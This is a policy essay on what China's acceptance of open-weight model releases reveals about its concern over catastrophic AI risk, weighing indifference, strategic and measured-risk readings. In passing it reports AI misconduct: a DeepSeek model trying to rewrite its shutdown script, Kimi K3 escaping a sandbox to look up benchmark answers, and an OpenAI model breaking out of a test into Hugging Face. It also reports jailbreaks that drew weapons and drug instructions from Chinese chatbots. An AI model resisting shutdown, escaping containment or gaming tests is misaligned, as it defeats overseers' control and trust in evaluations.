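# What China's Acceptance of Open-Weight AI Releases Says About Its Concern Over Catastrophic Risk

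## Open-weight releases in China and the question they raise

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to any input. Since January 2025, Chinese companies have released many such models, some close to the best in the world at the time. The Chinese government could have stopped these releases but has not. Many researchers fear that models this capable, or somewhat more so, could help someone mount a devastating cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could escape human control. Observers disagree about whether China's leaders share that fear, and much of their debate concerns the open releases.

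### What it means to publish the weights

A model's weights are a set of files. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the New York-based site where developers post their models, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Anyone who copies the files can, without asking Moonshot, run the model on their own machines, train it further on material they choose, and give the altered version to others. Moonshot has no way of seeing what they do.

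The alternative is hosted access, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can close an account, add a filter or take the model down. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall traces much of the dispute over open models to the fact that a company hosting its model can change the safeguards as new risks emerge, while people who hold the weights can remove them.

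People who download a model's weights get the effects of its safety training, such as refusing certain requests, though they can train these away. They don't get the filters and monitoring that run on the developer's servers. The startup DeepSeek accounted for this in a risk policy published on December 3, 2026. It will test candidates for open release without service-level safeguards because strangers could run them that way, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported. A model that passes for hosted service will not automatically qualify for download, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The same article says that about a week before the policy came out, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the provider's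 guardrails and 12% with them.

Publication also can't be undone. If Moonshot deleted its files from Hugging Face, the copies people had already made would still work, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Constantin also mentions that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 because it had escaped a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to find a benchmark's answers online. Its weights had been public since late July. Cheating on a test is not a catastrophe, but if testers had discovered a more dangerous behavior in August, it would also have been too late to withdraw the weights.

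Not everyone can run the most capable open models at full capacity, because that can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, as Webster pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A lone amateur does not have such hardware, but a government, a company or a well-funded criminal group may have it or be able to rent it. Developers also publish much smaller models, some light enough for a smartphone, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues observed in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

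The lack of outside control can also be useful. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's platform. Hugging Face wanted to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions kept them from analysing some of the malicious code. Hall reports that the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

### Open weights and open-source software

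Chinese officials and journalists mostly say "open source" when they mean open weights. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) states that, for AI models, the term refers primarily to the weights. The term means something stronger in ordinary software, where a programmer publishes the human-readable instructions behind a program so that others can check what it does and rebuild it.

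Many people would reserve "open-source AI" for releases that include the training data and training code, which Meinhardt and colleagues found to be uncommon. Someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can use and change it but cannot recreate it from scratch. They also cannot tell from reading its 2.8 trillion numbers what the model will do in a situation that nobody has tried. An outsider may find a hidden flaw in open-source software by reading the code, but finding one in a model depends mainly on running the right test.

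Licences vary as well. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits nearly everything, and Alibaba released Qwen3 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Such terms constrain companies that worry about lawsuits but do nothing to stop a user who is planning a mass killing, so catastrophic risk depends on whether the weights can be downloaded and hardly at all on the licence.

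### The releases, from DeepSeek R1 to December 2026

DeepSeek had published weights before, but outsiders began to pay attention with R1, which it released on January 20, 2025. The model's efficiency alarmed investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the next important releases that year were Alibaba's Qwen3 on April 29, Moonshot's Kimi K2 on July 11, and GLM-4.5 from the startup Z.ai on July 28. Baidu's chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June the company released Ernie 4.5 as an open model. By early December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

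The models of 2026 were much larger than R1, which had 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). DeepSeek V4 had 1.6 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 about a month before Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). K3 ranked third in the world on tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

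Alibaba followed on August 3 with the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). A post on the Korean forum for the programming library PyTorch, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), reports that this was the first model in Alibaba's top "Max" line to appear with downloadable weights. Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed while opening smaller ones.

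In October, an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash headed the list of new open models in Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026). On October 23, Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service and promised the weights by November 4 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). The weights were out by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot said it had first removed hacking-related material from the training data. With both K3 and K3.1 Pro, the company ran the model on its own servers for a little less than two weeks before releasing the weights, and during that time the company or an official could still have withheld them.

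Then Alibaba closed its flagship again. Qwen4-Max, which it launched on November 16, is available only as a hosted service, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Small and medium-sized Qwen4 models were to follow as open releases, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, and TechNode reported that one of them, Qwen4-35B-A3B, appeared in early December. Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider and has an obvious commercial reason to keep its best model on its own servers, so the closing of Qwen4-Max is weak evidence of official alarm. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but its December policy would allow it to withhold them for safety reasons. If a model matches the leading closed models in a dangerous field, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

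### Misuse and loss of control

Open weights affect two kinds of catastrophic risk differently. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, especially through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control is when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek's policy covers both risks and describes loss of control in nearly these words.

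Open-weight release contributes directly to the risk of misuse because no one can refuse a malicious user who wants the model's help. This risk begins on the day of release. The marginal risk is the difference between the harm someone could do with the model once its safeguards are removed and the harm they could have done anyway with search engines, textbooks and existing models. It may be small even for a model that sounds alarming on its own.

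Loss of control is different, because a model that resists correction is dangerous even on its developer's own servers. Open release does remove a remedy, though. A company that finds a dangerous tendency in a hosted model can switch the model off for everyone, but if the weights are already published, it can only issue a warning. 刘 reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that is able to deceive from one that is also inclined to. The distinction is sensible, but anyone with a model's weights can train in a new inclination after release, so tests on the original may reveal little about modified versions.

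A government could therefore fear misuse far more than loss of control, or the reverse. Officials who were very afraid of misuse would probably hold back any model with strong hacking or biology skills now. If they mainly feared losing control, they might reasonably allow the release of current models and object only to more autonomous ones. So the releases of 2025 and 2026 are probably better evidence of Beijing's view of misuse than of its view of loss of control.

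### Tolerating, promoting and not deciding

Saying that Beijing "accepts" open release could mean several things. Officials may have looked at a model, judged the risk bearable and allowed its release, which is tolerance. They may want more such models and work to get them, which is promotion. Or the people with the power to stop the release may never have considered whether to, in which case there is no decision to interpret.

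State promotion of open source is easy to document, at least in general terms. The state's 2017 AI plan championed it. On July 17, 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping said that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", though he also called for stronger risk awareness in the same speech. Twelve days later, the state news agency Xinhua celebrated Kimi K3 in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), contrasting it with a Western "closed" path. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the state had mostly helped open-weight developers by fostering a favourable environment rather than by subsidising them directly. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no state support, and China's premier invited its founder to a high-level symposium only after its V3 model had become widely known.

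Still, the government can promote openness as a policy without having approved Kimi K3 in particular. Webster reasons that because the government has the means to stop a release, legal or otherwise, officials must have found the risk of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 bearable. That follows only if officials assessed the risk. If nobody in authority asked what K3 could do for a would-be bioterrorist, the government's inaction is evidence of its attention or expertise, not of how it judged the risk.

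Webster also argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against security. The two claims are compatible only if the first means merely that no one was alarmed enough to step in. By October 2026, officials had given open releases as a class some thought. The commerce ministry's draft export controls of that month proposed requiring advance approval to share frontier models abroad, and Brand and Lambert note that open-source technology would get automatic approval.

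### Three readings and what turns on them

On the indifference reading, Beijing permits open release because it cares little about catastrophic AI risk. On the strategic reading, it does so to gain influence and market share and to compete technologically. On the measured-risk reading, it takes catastrophic risk seriously but judges the models released so far to be below the danger point. The strategic reading describes a motive and is compatible with either of the others, since a government that wants market share may or may not have checked that the risk is tolerable.

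The answer matters to people who disagree about whether to cooperate with China on AI safety, a subject that Hall expected Xi and President Donald Trump to discuss when they met in September 2026. If the indifference reading is right, an agreement would restrain only the side that intended to honor it, and caution by American companies would achieve little, because models with comparable capabilities would be available to download some time later. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, doubts that American restrictions can stop capable models from spreading. If the strategic reading is the full explanation, Beijing might give up open release for something it wants more, such as access to advanced chips, and the talks would be about what to offer in exchange.

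The measured-risk reading is most useful to those who favour cooperation. If it is correct, Beijing would stop a release for its own reasons once the danger passed some threshold, and Beijing and Washington could usefully compare test results and argue about where that threshold lies. A sceptic could accept this and still not rely on it, because Beijing's private threshold may be much higher than the one Washington would choose.

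## The view that permission shows indifference to catastrophe

Some observers doubt that Beijing has any such threshold. Chinese regulators check how a chatbot talks about Taiwan, while Chinese companies publish models that will attempt a cyberattack on request. To these observers, this suggests that officials worry much less about mass harm than about dissent. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

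1. The Chinese government can stop a company from publishing a model's weights.
2. Nobody can recall weights after publication, so officials who feared a model would have to act beforehand.
3. Chinese companies have published capable models with weak safeguards, and users can strip out even those.
4. The government already makes developers test their models for political content, so it has the authority and the staff to make demands of them.
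5. It has made no comparable demands about weapons or cyberattacks before letting the weights out.
6. Therefore, it gives catastrophic risk little weight.

Much of this is widely accepted, even by Webster, who accepts the first step but does not draw this conclusion. The argument depends most on the comparison with political censorship. Without it, the same reasoning would show that the US government is indifferent too, since American companies are also free to publish weights. Permission from a government that seldom regulates software would be weak evidence of indifference, but China's government regulates chatbots in detail, so a general reluctance to interfere can't explain why it allows the releases.

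### The evidence on safeguards

In late 2025, Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making fentanyl, explosives and anthrax. He used a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier but that OpenAI had long since blocked. The DeepSeek tests included the company's own website, and Qwen3-Max was available only as a hosted service. The failures therefore occurred on services that Chinese regulators supervise and can't be blamed on open weights. This supports people who favor a hard line toward Beijing more than a test on downloaded weights would have. But Colville did not measure how much the answers added to what a determined person could find elsewhere, so the tests are better evidence of lax filtering than of a new danger.

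Safeguards have also lapsed from one model to the next. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a test of questions about harmful uses of biology. When Tencent and ByteDance moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the share of these questions refused fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models. Refusals recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the drop. A Chinese regulator running such a test should have noticed, so either no one in authority was checking or no one was concerned enough to intervene before outsiders published the scores.

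Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A laboratory may test without publishing, so the count is a better measure of openness about safety than of safety itself. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 suggests more concern, but it is the company's own policy and reveals little about Beijing's attitude without evidence that officials asked for it.

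### Who infers indifference, and who sees only danger

Colville comes closest to making the whole argument. Colville writes that the government's attitude to AI safety "becomes clearest when it conflicts with national strategy", and uses open-source AI as the example. Chinese companies and government-run industry associations had long known that bad actors could download powerful models. They seemed to have been working on solutions since the start of 2025 but had offered no concrete fix. Colville thinks a fix would probably make the models less accessible, and open source has been a key part of state strategy since the 2021 five-year plan. Colville therefore expects "China first, not safety first".

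Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, writes in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* that a blunter version pervades American policy and technology circles: "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" The host of *Chinese AI*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Tse, has heard much the same and says that people use it to justify aggressive development timelines and export controls on chips. Tse rejects the line, and the host doubts it. Their accounts are good evidence that it is popular, but they include little about the reasons its believers would give.

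CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), which is nearly as severe, calls China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations" probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk that the two powers could influence. This criticism is about how people in China build and use technology. It gives the government some credit for having rules, and it doesn't depend on open-weight releases. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2023) warned that Beijing's desire to hasten progress had invited disaster before. Haste is consistent with indifference to catastrophe, but governments that fear an accident can also hurry.

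Most other hawks argue instead that Chinese models endanger the United States. In *Red Lines*, for example, Remler argues that the models can already contribute to offensive hacking, that they spread the party's ideology, and that foreign users will come to depend on them. Remler's case doesn't depend on what Chinese officials believe, because widespread adoption gives Beijing leverage and intelligence opportunities "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". On officials' priorities, Remler writes that China's AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense" and is an instrument of political control. But on biological weapons Remler criticizes the developers most harshly, and mostly leaves uncontrolled autonomous behavior to other researchers. Someone arguing that Beijing is indifferent to catastrophe could use much of *Red Lines*, but Remler does not draw that conclusion.

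American officials have mostly made the same kind of claim. Remler quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning the UN Security Council in September 2025 that improper use of AI could erode deterrence and reinforce political control. Vice President Vance has said that authoritarian regimes use stolen AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. These are charges of hostile intent, or at least of hostile use. The Washington Examiner's *China’s ‘open source’ AI isn’t a gift — it’s a Trojan horse* makes a similar charge. If it is right, someone in Beijing has thought hard about how the releases will affect foreigners, so the problem with China's government is not inattention.

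Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, takes a hard line on China's access to chips, but he doesn't infer from its acceptance of open-weight releases that Beijing is indifferent to catastrophe. In a July 2026 statement posted by Anthropic, he wrote that open-weight models potentially carry more risk of cyberattack and biological attack than closed ones, and that "it does not matter whether they come from China or anywhere else". He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. These would need Beijing's participation to be effective, which he thinks may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that both companies sell closed models and stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones. That is a reason to treat their estimates of the danger with care, but it has less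 bearing on Amodei's guess about Beijing, which is more generous than it would need to be if Anthropic were trying to discredit Chinese rivals.

### What Chinese rules demand on politics and on weapons

Companies must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet its standards before they can legally launch the model in China. Remler cites rules from 2022 and 2023 under which AI systems must "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to generate content that "subverts state power". The same rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters.

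A technical standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out the tests. Colville described it in an earlier article for the China Media Project (2025). Developers must filter their training data and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly, that covers every language and type of content the service supports. The standard lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the standard, tests whether a model's answers treat advocating for human rights as a possible threat to state power. When Colville asked Z.ai's GLM-4.5 one of these questions, about democratization in Taiwan, the model replied that no such process existed.

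The list covers more than political risks. Some of the 31 risks match international standards, and the heading on socialist values includes terrorism and national security, which could cover a request for help with a bomb. But in the sample questions, academic research and public artwork can count as terrorism. On biology, Remler says that Chinese regulations "nominally" require guardrails, yet no technical paper on a Chinese model mentions testing for biological risks. On hacking, Remler cites a binding 2021 rule that makes Chinese entities report software vulnerabilities to the government before disclosing them publicly. The rule gives the state early knowledge of the flaws but does not stop a model from helping a criminal find them.

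Chinese officials do write about catastrophic misuse. Their AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, warns of losing control over "knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" (translation quoted by Geopolitical Monitor) and of extremists acquiring them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that this version covered open-source models' risks, and catastrophic risks generally, in more depth than its predecessor. But the framework only recommends measures, such as a system for assessing AI safety, whereas a company that fails the regulator's political tests can't legally launch its model. Even Webster agrees that the rules aim at political content and social stability more than at catastrophic cyber or biological misuse, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

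The contrast is real, but it has a partly innocent explanation. Political tests are easy to write, because a regulator knows what answer it wants about Taiwan and can hire people to check 2,000 answers. It is much harder to test whether a model would enable someone to grow a pathogen that they could not have grown otherwise, and the Carnegie Endowment describes the science of measuring such things as immature worldwide, including in China. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what regulators know how to do. This doesn't explain Colville's jailbreaks, though. An American competitor had blocked the same trick long before, so blocking it took no new science and only required someone to insist on it, as Chinese regulators are used to doing.

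### Webster's reply on political control

The party is anxious about political content, yet it lets anyone download a model and run it in private. Webster thinks officials feel secure, probably with reason. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of Chinese people online has to pass through several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so a dissident who used a model to organize a protest would probably leave a trail. Training also builds some political discipline into the weights. Remler cites tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in which Chinese models repeated party positions even when the testers ran them on their own machines, without a company filter. Remler agrees that the party is confident, and takes its eagerness to spread AI as a sign of how robust its control is.

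The reply weakens the indifference argument more than Webster says. Users can train the political limits out of downloaded weights, just as they can train out a refusal to discuss nerve gas. Beijing still allows the weights to be released, and nobody thinks it is indifferent to political control. Evidently a government can care a great deal about a risk and still permit open release, as long as it trusts its other defenses.

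A hawk should then ask what other defenses there are against a biological attack. China's monitored internet does little to stop a terrorist in another country who runs a Chinese model offline. Webster mentions that developers can keep key information out of the training data or train a model to refuse, and that officials may decide this is enough for China. But users can undo the refusals, and without the missing biological tests it is hard to see how officials would know whether either measure had worked. Webster's account explains very well why the party is calm about dissidents using open models, but it does much less to explain why the party would be calm about bioterrorists using them.

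### From "did not forbid" to "does not care"

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow directly, because officials may have judged the risk bearable. It would be a weaker defense to say that no one with the power to stop a release ever asked about the risk. An official who overlooks one release may just be busy, but if no one in the whole government asked what the models could help a terrorist do during two years of releases, it would be fair to say that the government does not care.

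Colville's conclusion, "China first, not safety first", is weaker than a claim of indifference. It describes a ranking of two goals, and a government's ranking can depend on how much danger it sees. Parents who let a child cycle to school rank exercise and independence above avoiding a small chance of an accident. They aren't indifferent to accidents, and they would stop the cycling if the road became much more dangerous. To show indifference, the hawks need a case in which Chinese officials believed that a model could cause a catastrophe and released it anyway. Weak safeguards and missing tests aren't enough, because they don't show what the officials believed.

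Putting the party first also gives officials a selfish reason to fear some catastrophes. An engineered pandemic would cross borders and threaten the party's hold on power as well as everyone's lives. Officials have less selfish reason to fear a cyberattack on American hospitals. The indifference argument is therefore more plausible for hacking with foreign victims than for engineered pandemics, although Webster notes that criminals could also use a Chinese model against Chinese systems, and that China would be blamed for a disaster abroad.

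The hawks answer that actions matter more than statements, and that speculation about private beliefs is irrelevant when the failures are visible. They have good reasons to discount official language. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Chinese leaders for years promised "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI in contexts that suggested national security and state control more than the systems' technical safety. Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, which makes such promises ambiguous. Colville found that the expert commentary issued with Framework 2.0 recommends the document as a way to "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand globally.

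Colville also cites China's record. Provincial governments constantly flouted environmental rules during the growth of the 1990s and 2000s, and in late 2025 a self-driving test car from the company Hello ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, although China already had standards for such vehicles. These cases give good reason to doubt that China will enforce its safety rules, but they are weak evidence of what the central leadership believes, because in both the government had written rules and companies or local officials got around them.

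Judging Beijing by its actions means also counting those that don't fit the view that it is indifferent to catastrophe. Colville wrote in 2025 that Xi Jinping's international commitments made a U-turn on open source "an impossibility". But by July 2026, the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and a commentary from CNAS (2026), which is seldom lenient toward China, concluded that Beijing was beginning to grapple with the conflict between openness and security. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described officials converging on a system in which frontier models would face a security review before release. Hawks can point to the automatic approval for open-source technology in October's draft export controls, but officials could have drafted that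 exemption to get the world to use Chinese models.

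## The view that openness serves influence and competition

Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing thinks a country could lead in AI without having the strongest model, as long as its models are widely used. In this account, Beijing therefore favors AI that is cheap, open-weight and easy to export through diplomacy. On this strategic reading, officials let Moonshot publish Kimi K3 because the release benefits China.

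### What the state could gain

Influence abroad is the benefit Chinese leaders discuss most openly. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that Beijing set up to close what it calls the "intelligence gap" for developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, through which China offered poorer countries development finance before Washington proposed an alternative. WAICO mainly offers access to models. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, report that Xi attended the Shanghai conference for the first time to launch WAICO, and that he warned of "new historical injustices" if access to AI remains unequal. Some Chinese scholars also hope for influence over standards. Zhang Huibin, a law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects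 countries that take the models to "naturally accept" Chinese technical standards and governance norms.

Sharma argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that countries come to depend on what surrounds an open model rather than on the file itself, since the developer has no hold over a downloaded copy. The dependence comes from the chips, the cloud services, the engineers whom Huawei has trained on its own products, and above all the next release, which a country needs if it wants to keep up. Sharma sees the same pattern in telecoms, where China financed cheap Huawei equipment that many countries later found too deeply embedded to remove. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" that was a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. But Sharma concedes that the dependence is still shallow. A ministry that can switch to an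 American model next quarter isn't locked in, and Southeast Asia's leading regional models deliberately build on both Chinese and American ones.

The US government has strengthened the case for Chinese models by making access to American ones look unreliable. It briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, and The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* says that unpredictable American rules on access encourage the adoption of Chinese models. Buyers who fear being cut off have good reason to want open weights, because nobody can withdraw them once they are downloaded.

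Open models also put pressure on the prices of closed American ones. If a free model is good enough for most work, OpenAI and Anthropic have to charge less, which leaves them less money to train the next model. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) says Chinese models offer something like 90% of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the cost. American companies have a lot of money at risk, because they will spend roughly $700 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and computing power, according to The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026). Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that America's strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

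The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* goes further and calls the models an economic weapon aimed at American AI. That description implies intent, which falling prices can't establish, because prices would fall just as far if Moonshot only wanted customers. Prices also have not collapsed. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) note in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper for the Takshashila Institution in India, that businesses still pay a premium for the latest closed models.

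Open releases bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that open source benefits the company by driving demand for AI, because people who build on a free Qwen model need computers to run it, which Alibaba rents out. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit a significant part of this growth to developers using Qwen. Moonshot has no comparable cloud business, but Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Sharma cites reports that the company's revenue from hosted access has tripled since the release. Chinese chipmakers also benefit, since they can tune their hardware to a model whose weights they have. Eight of them had DeepSeek's new model running on the day it came out in the spring of 2026.

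Webster points out that openness also helps a startup get noticed by investors and possible recruits. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, told an interviewer that DeepSeek R1's success changed the leadership's minds by showing that a company could give its model away, become famous for it, and still earn some money from hosted access. Li added that Americans "just don't accept your API" when the company behind it is Chinese. An American customer who won't send data to a server in Beijing may still be willing to run the model on its own servers.

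The last gain is computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. A company with few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. Publishing the weights eases this because other people can run the model on their own machines. Cheung and Wang add that developers around the world improve the models for free. But Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has said that openness doesn't improve the base model, though it does help the company find customers who build on it.

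Kotasthane and colleagues reject the chip shortage as the main explanation, arguing that Chinese cloud providers have had spare capacity for serving users and that Alibaba, which has the most computing power, has also released the most open models. The second point is weaker than it looks because most of Alibaba's releases are small and it has repeatedly kept its largest models closed, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have far less hardware, publish their flagships. A chip shortage would produce this pattern, but so would the fact that Alibaba has a cloud business and the startups don't, so it is hard to say how much the shortage matters.

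### How widely people use the models

No one can count every use of a model that runs on private machines, so the available figures are all indirect. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and also used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Hugging Face (2026) has also published figures, and Constellation Research quotes more from Hugging Face's August report. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks at which models scientists name in their papers.

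| Measure | Figure | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads | 1.15 billion Chinese, 723 million American | Lambert and Brand, to March 2026 | Requests for model files on Hugging Face since November 2023 |
| Share of downloads | 41% Chinese | Hugging Face, March 2026 | Downloads from the site over the past year |
| New derivatives | 70% based on Chinese models | Lambert and Brand, February 2026 | Altered versions that users uploaded to Hugging Face |
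| Qwen derivatives | 151,448 | Constellation Research, August 2026 | Altered versions of Alibaba's models on Hugging Face |
| Usage | 72.7% Chinese | Lambert and Brand, January 2026 | Text that the leading open models processed on OpenRouter |
| Use in science | 60.5% Chinese | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, August 2026 | Open-weight choices in papers that use a single model family |

China's lead in downloads is recent. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads and American developers 15.8%, according to the December 2025 brief by Meinhardt and colleagues for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its DigiChina project. By Lambert and Brand's count, total downloads of Chinese models grew almost twelvefold between March 2025 and March 2026.

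Some of the larger numbers should be treated with caution. In August 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported Alibaba's claim that its models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months. Lambert and Brand recorded 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, a month with a major release, and six months at that rate would come to less than a billion. Alibaba may be counting more models or more websites. The OpenRouter figure excludes closed models. A study of the same service that included them found that Chinese open models had nearly 30% of usage in late 2025, still a large rise from 1.2% a year earlier.

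Downloads are also a poor guide to how many people use a model. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, while a company that serves a million customers may download a model once. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is at least 280 times as large as those models.

The small models that account for most of the downloads are mostly not the ones that people fear. Beijing could forbid the release of anything as large as K3 and keep most of China's lead in downloads. It would lose prestige, much of the pressure on American prices, and a good part of the usage on OpenRouter, where large models do better. If officials allow frontier releases for strategic reasons, they are accepting the extra risk for those gains, since the wide use of Chinese models would explain only why they allow the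 small ones.

### Accepting a danger and never examining it

The strategic reading has two versions, and Moonshot publishes K3's weights in both. In one, an official who could stop the release has an estimate of how much K3 would help a hacker or someone trying to make a pathogen, and decides that these gains are worth the risk. In the other, the gains are so attractive that nobody asks for an estimate.

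Only the second version implies low concern about catastrophe. The first is compatible with considerable concern, just as a health ministry can approve a drug with a known side effect and still care about the patients who suffer it. This depends on how large officials estimated the risk to be. An official who released K3 to sell cloud services while thinking it quite likely to cause mass deaths would be callous, but nobody has produced evidence that a Chinese official believed this about any released model.

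Most analysts describe something like the first version. Webster expects officials to restrict open releases only when risks they can't otherwise reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Cheung and Wang call Beijing's support for open weights "a calculated strategy" that security concerns have not yet altered. They may well be right that officials weighed the risks to some extent, but neither article identifies an official assessment of what malicious users could do with a particular model.

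The word "security" makes the evidence harder to interpret because, in Cheung and Wang's account, Beijing's idea of security includes sovereignty and development. A ministry, a bank or the army can run a model offline on secret data if it has the weights, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. In this sense, openness makes China safer. Officials could therefore weigh openness against security carefully, conclude that they don't conflict, and never consider what a terrorist abroad might do with the same weights.

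Safeguards that barely reduce the gain from openness would help to tell the two versions apart. Officials who saw a danger and accepted it for that gain should still want any such safeguard. They might, for example, have developers remove material on pathogens from the training data, which would hardly affect a model's appeal to a programmer in Nairobi. Officials who never considered the danger would have no reason to ask. Remler's finding that no technical paper on a Chinese model mentions biological testing fits the second version better. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, which would fit the first version if officials had requested it, but the company may have acted on its own.

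### When openness stops paying

If officials permit open release for what it brings in, they should restrict it once it brings in too little, however safe the models are. Kotasthane and colleagues work this out in most detail. They expect restrictions to become rational for Beijing after three changes:

- The Chinese industry has shrunk to five to eight large companies, few enough for the government to coordinate.
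- Foreign developers have built so much on Chinese cloud services that leaving would be expensive.
- American prices have fallen so far, and other countries publish so many good models, that another free Chinese model adds little.

They think the first change is under way and the second has barely begun, and they predict gradual restrictions from about late 2028. Beijing might make companies sell hosted access for six months before publishing the weights, or require licences for foreign use of models above a certain size. They list national security as one reason to restrict, alongside diplomatic leverage and the chance for the surviving companies to charge more. As a counterexample, they note that China never restricted its exports of solar panels despite dominating the market, because it profited only as long as the world kept installing them.

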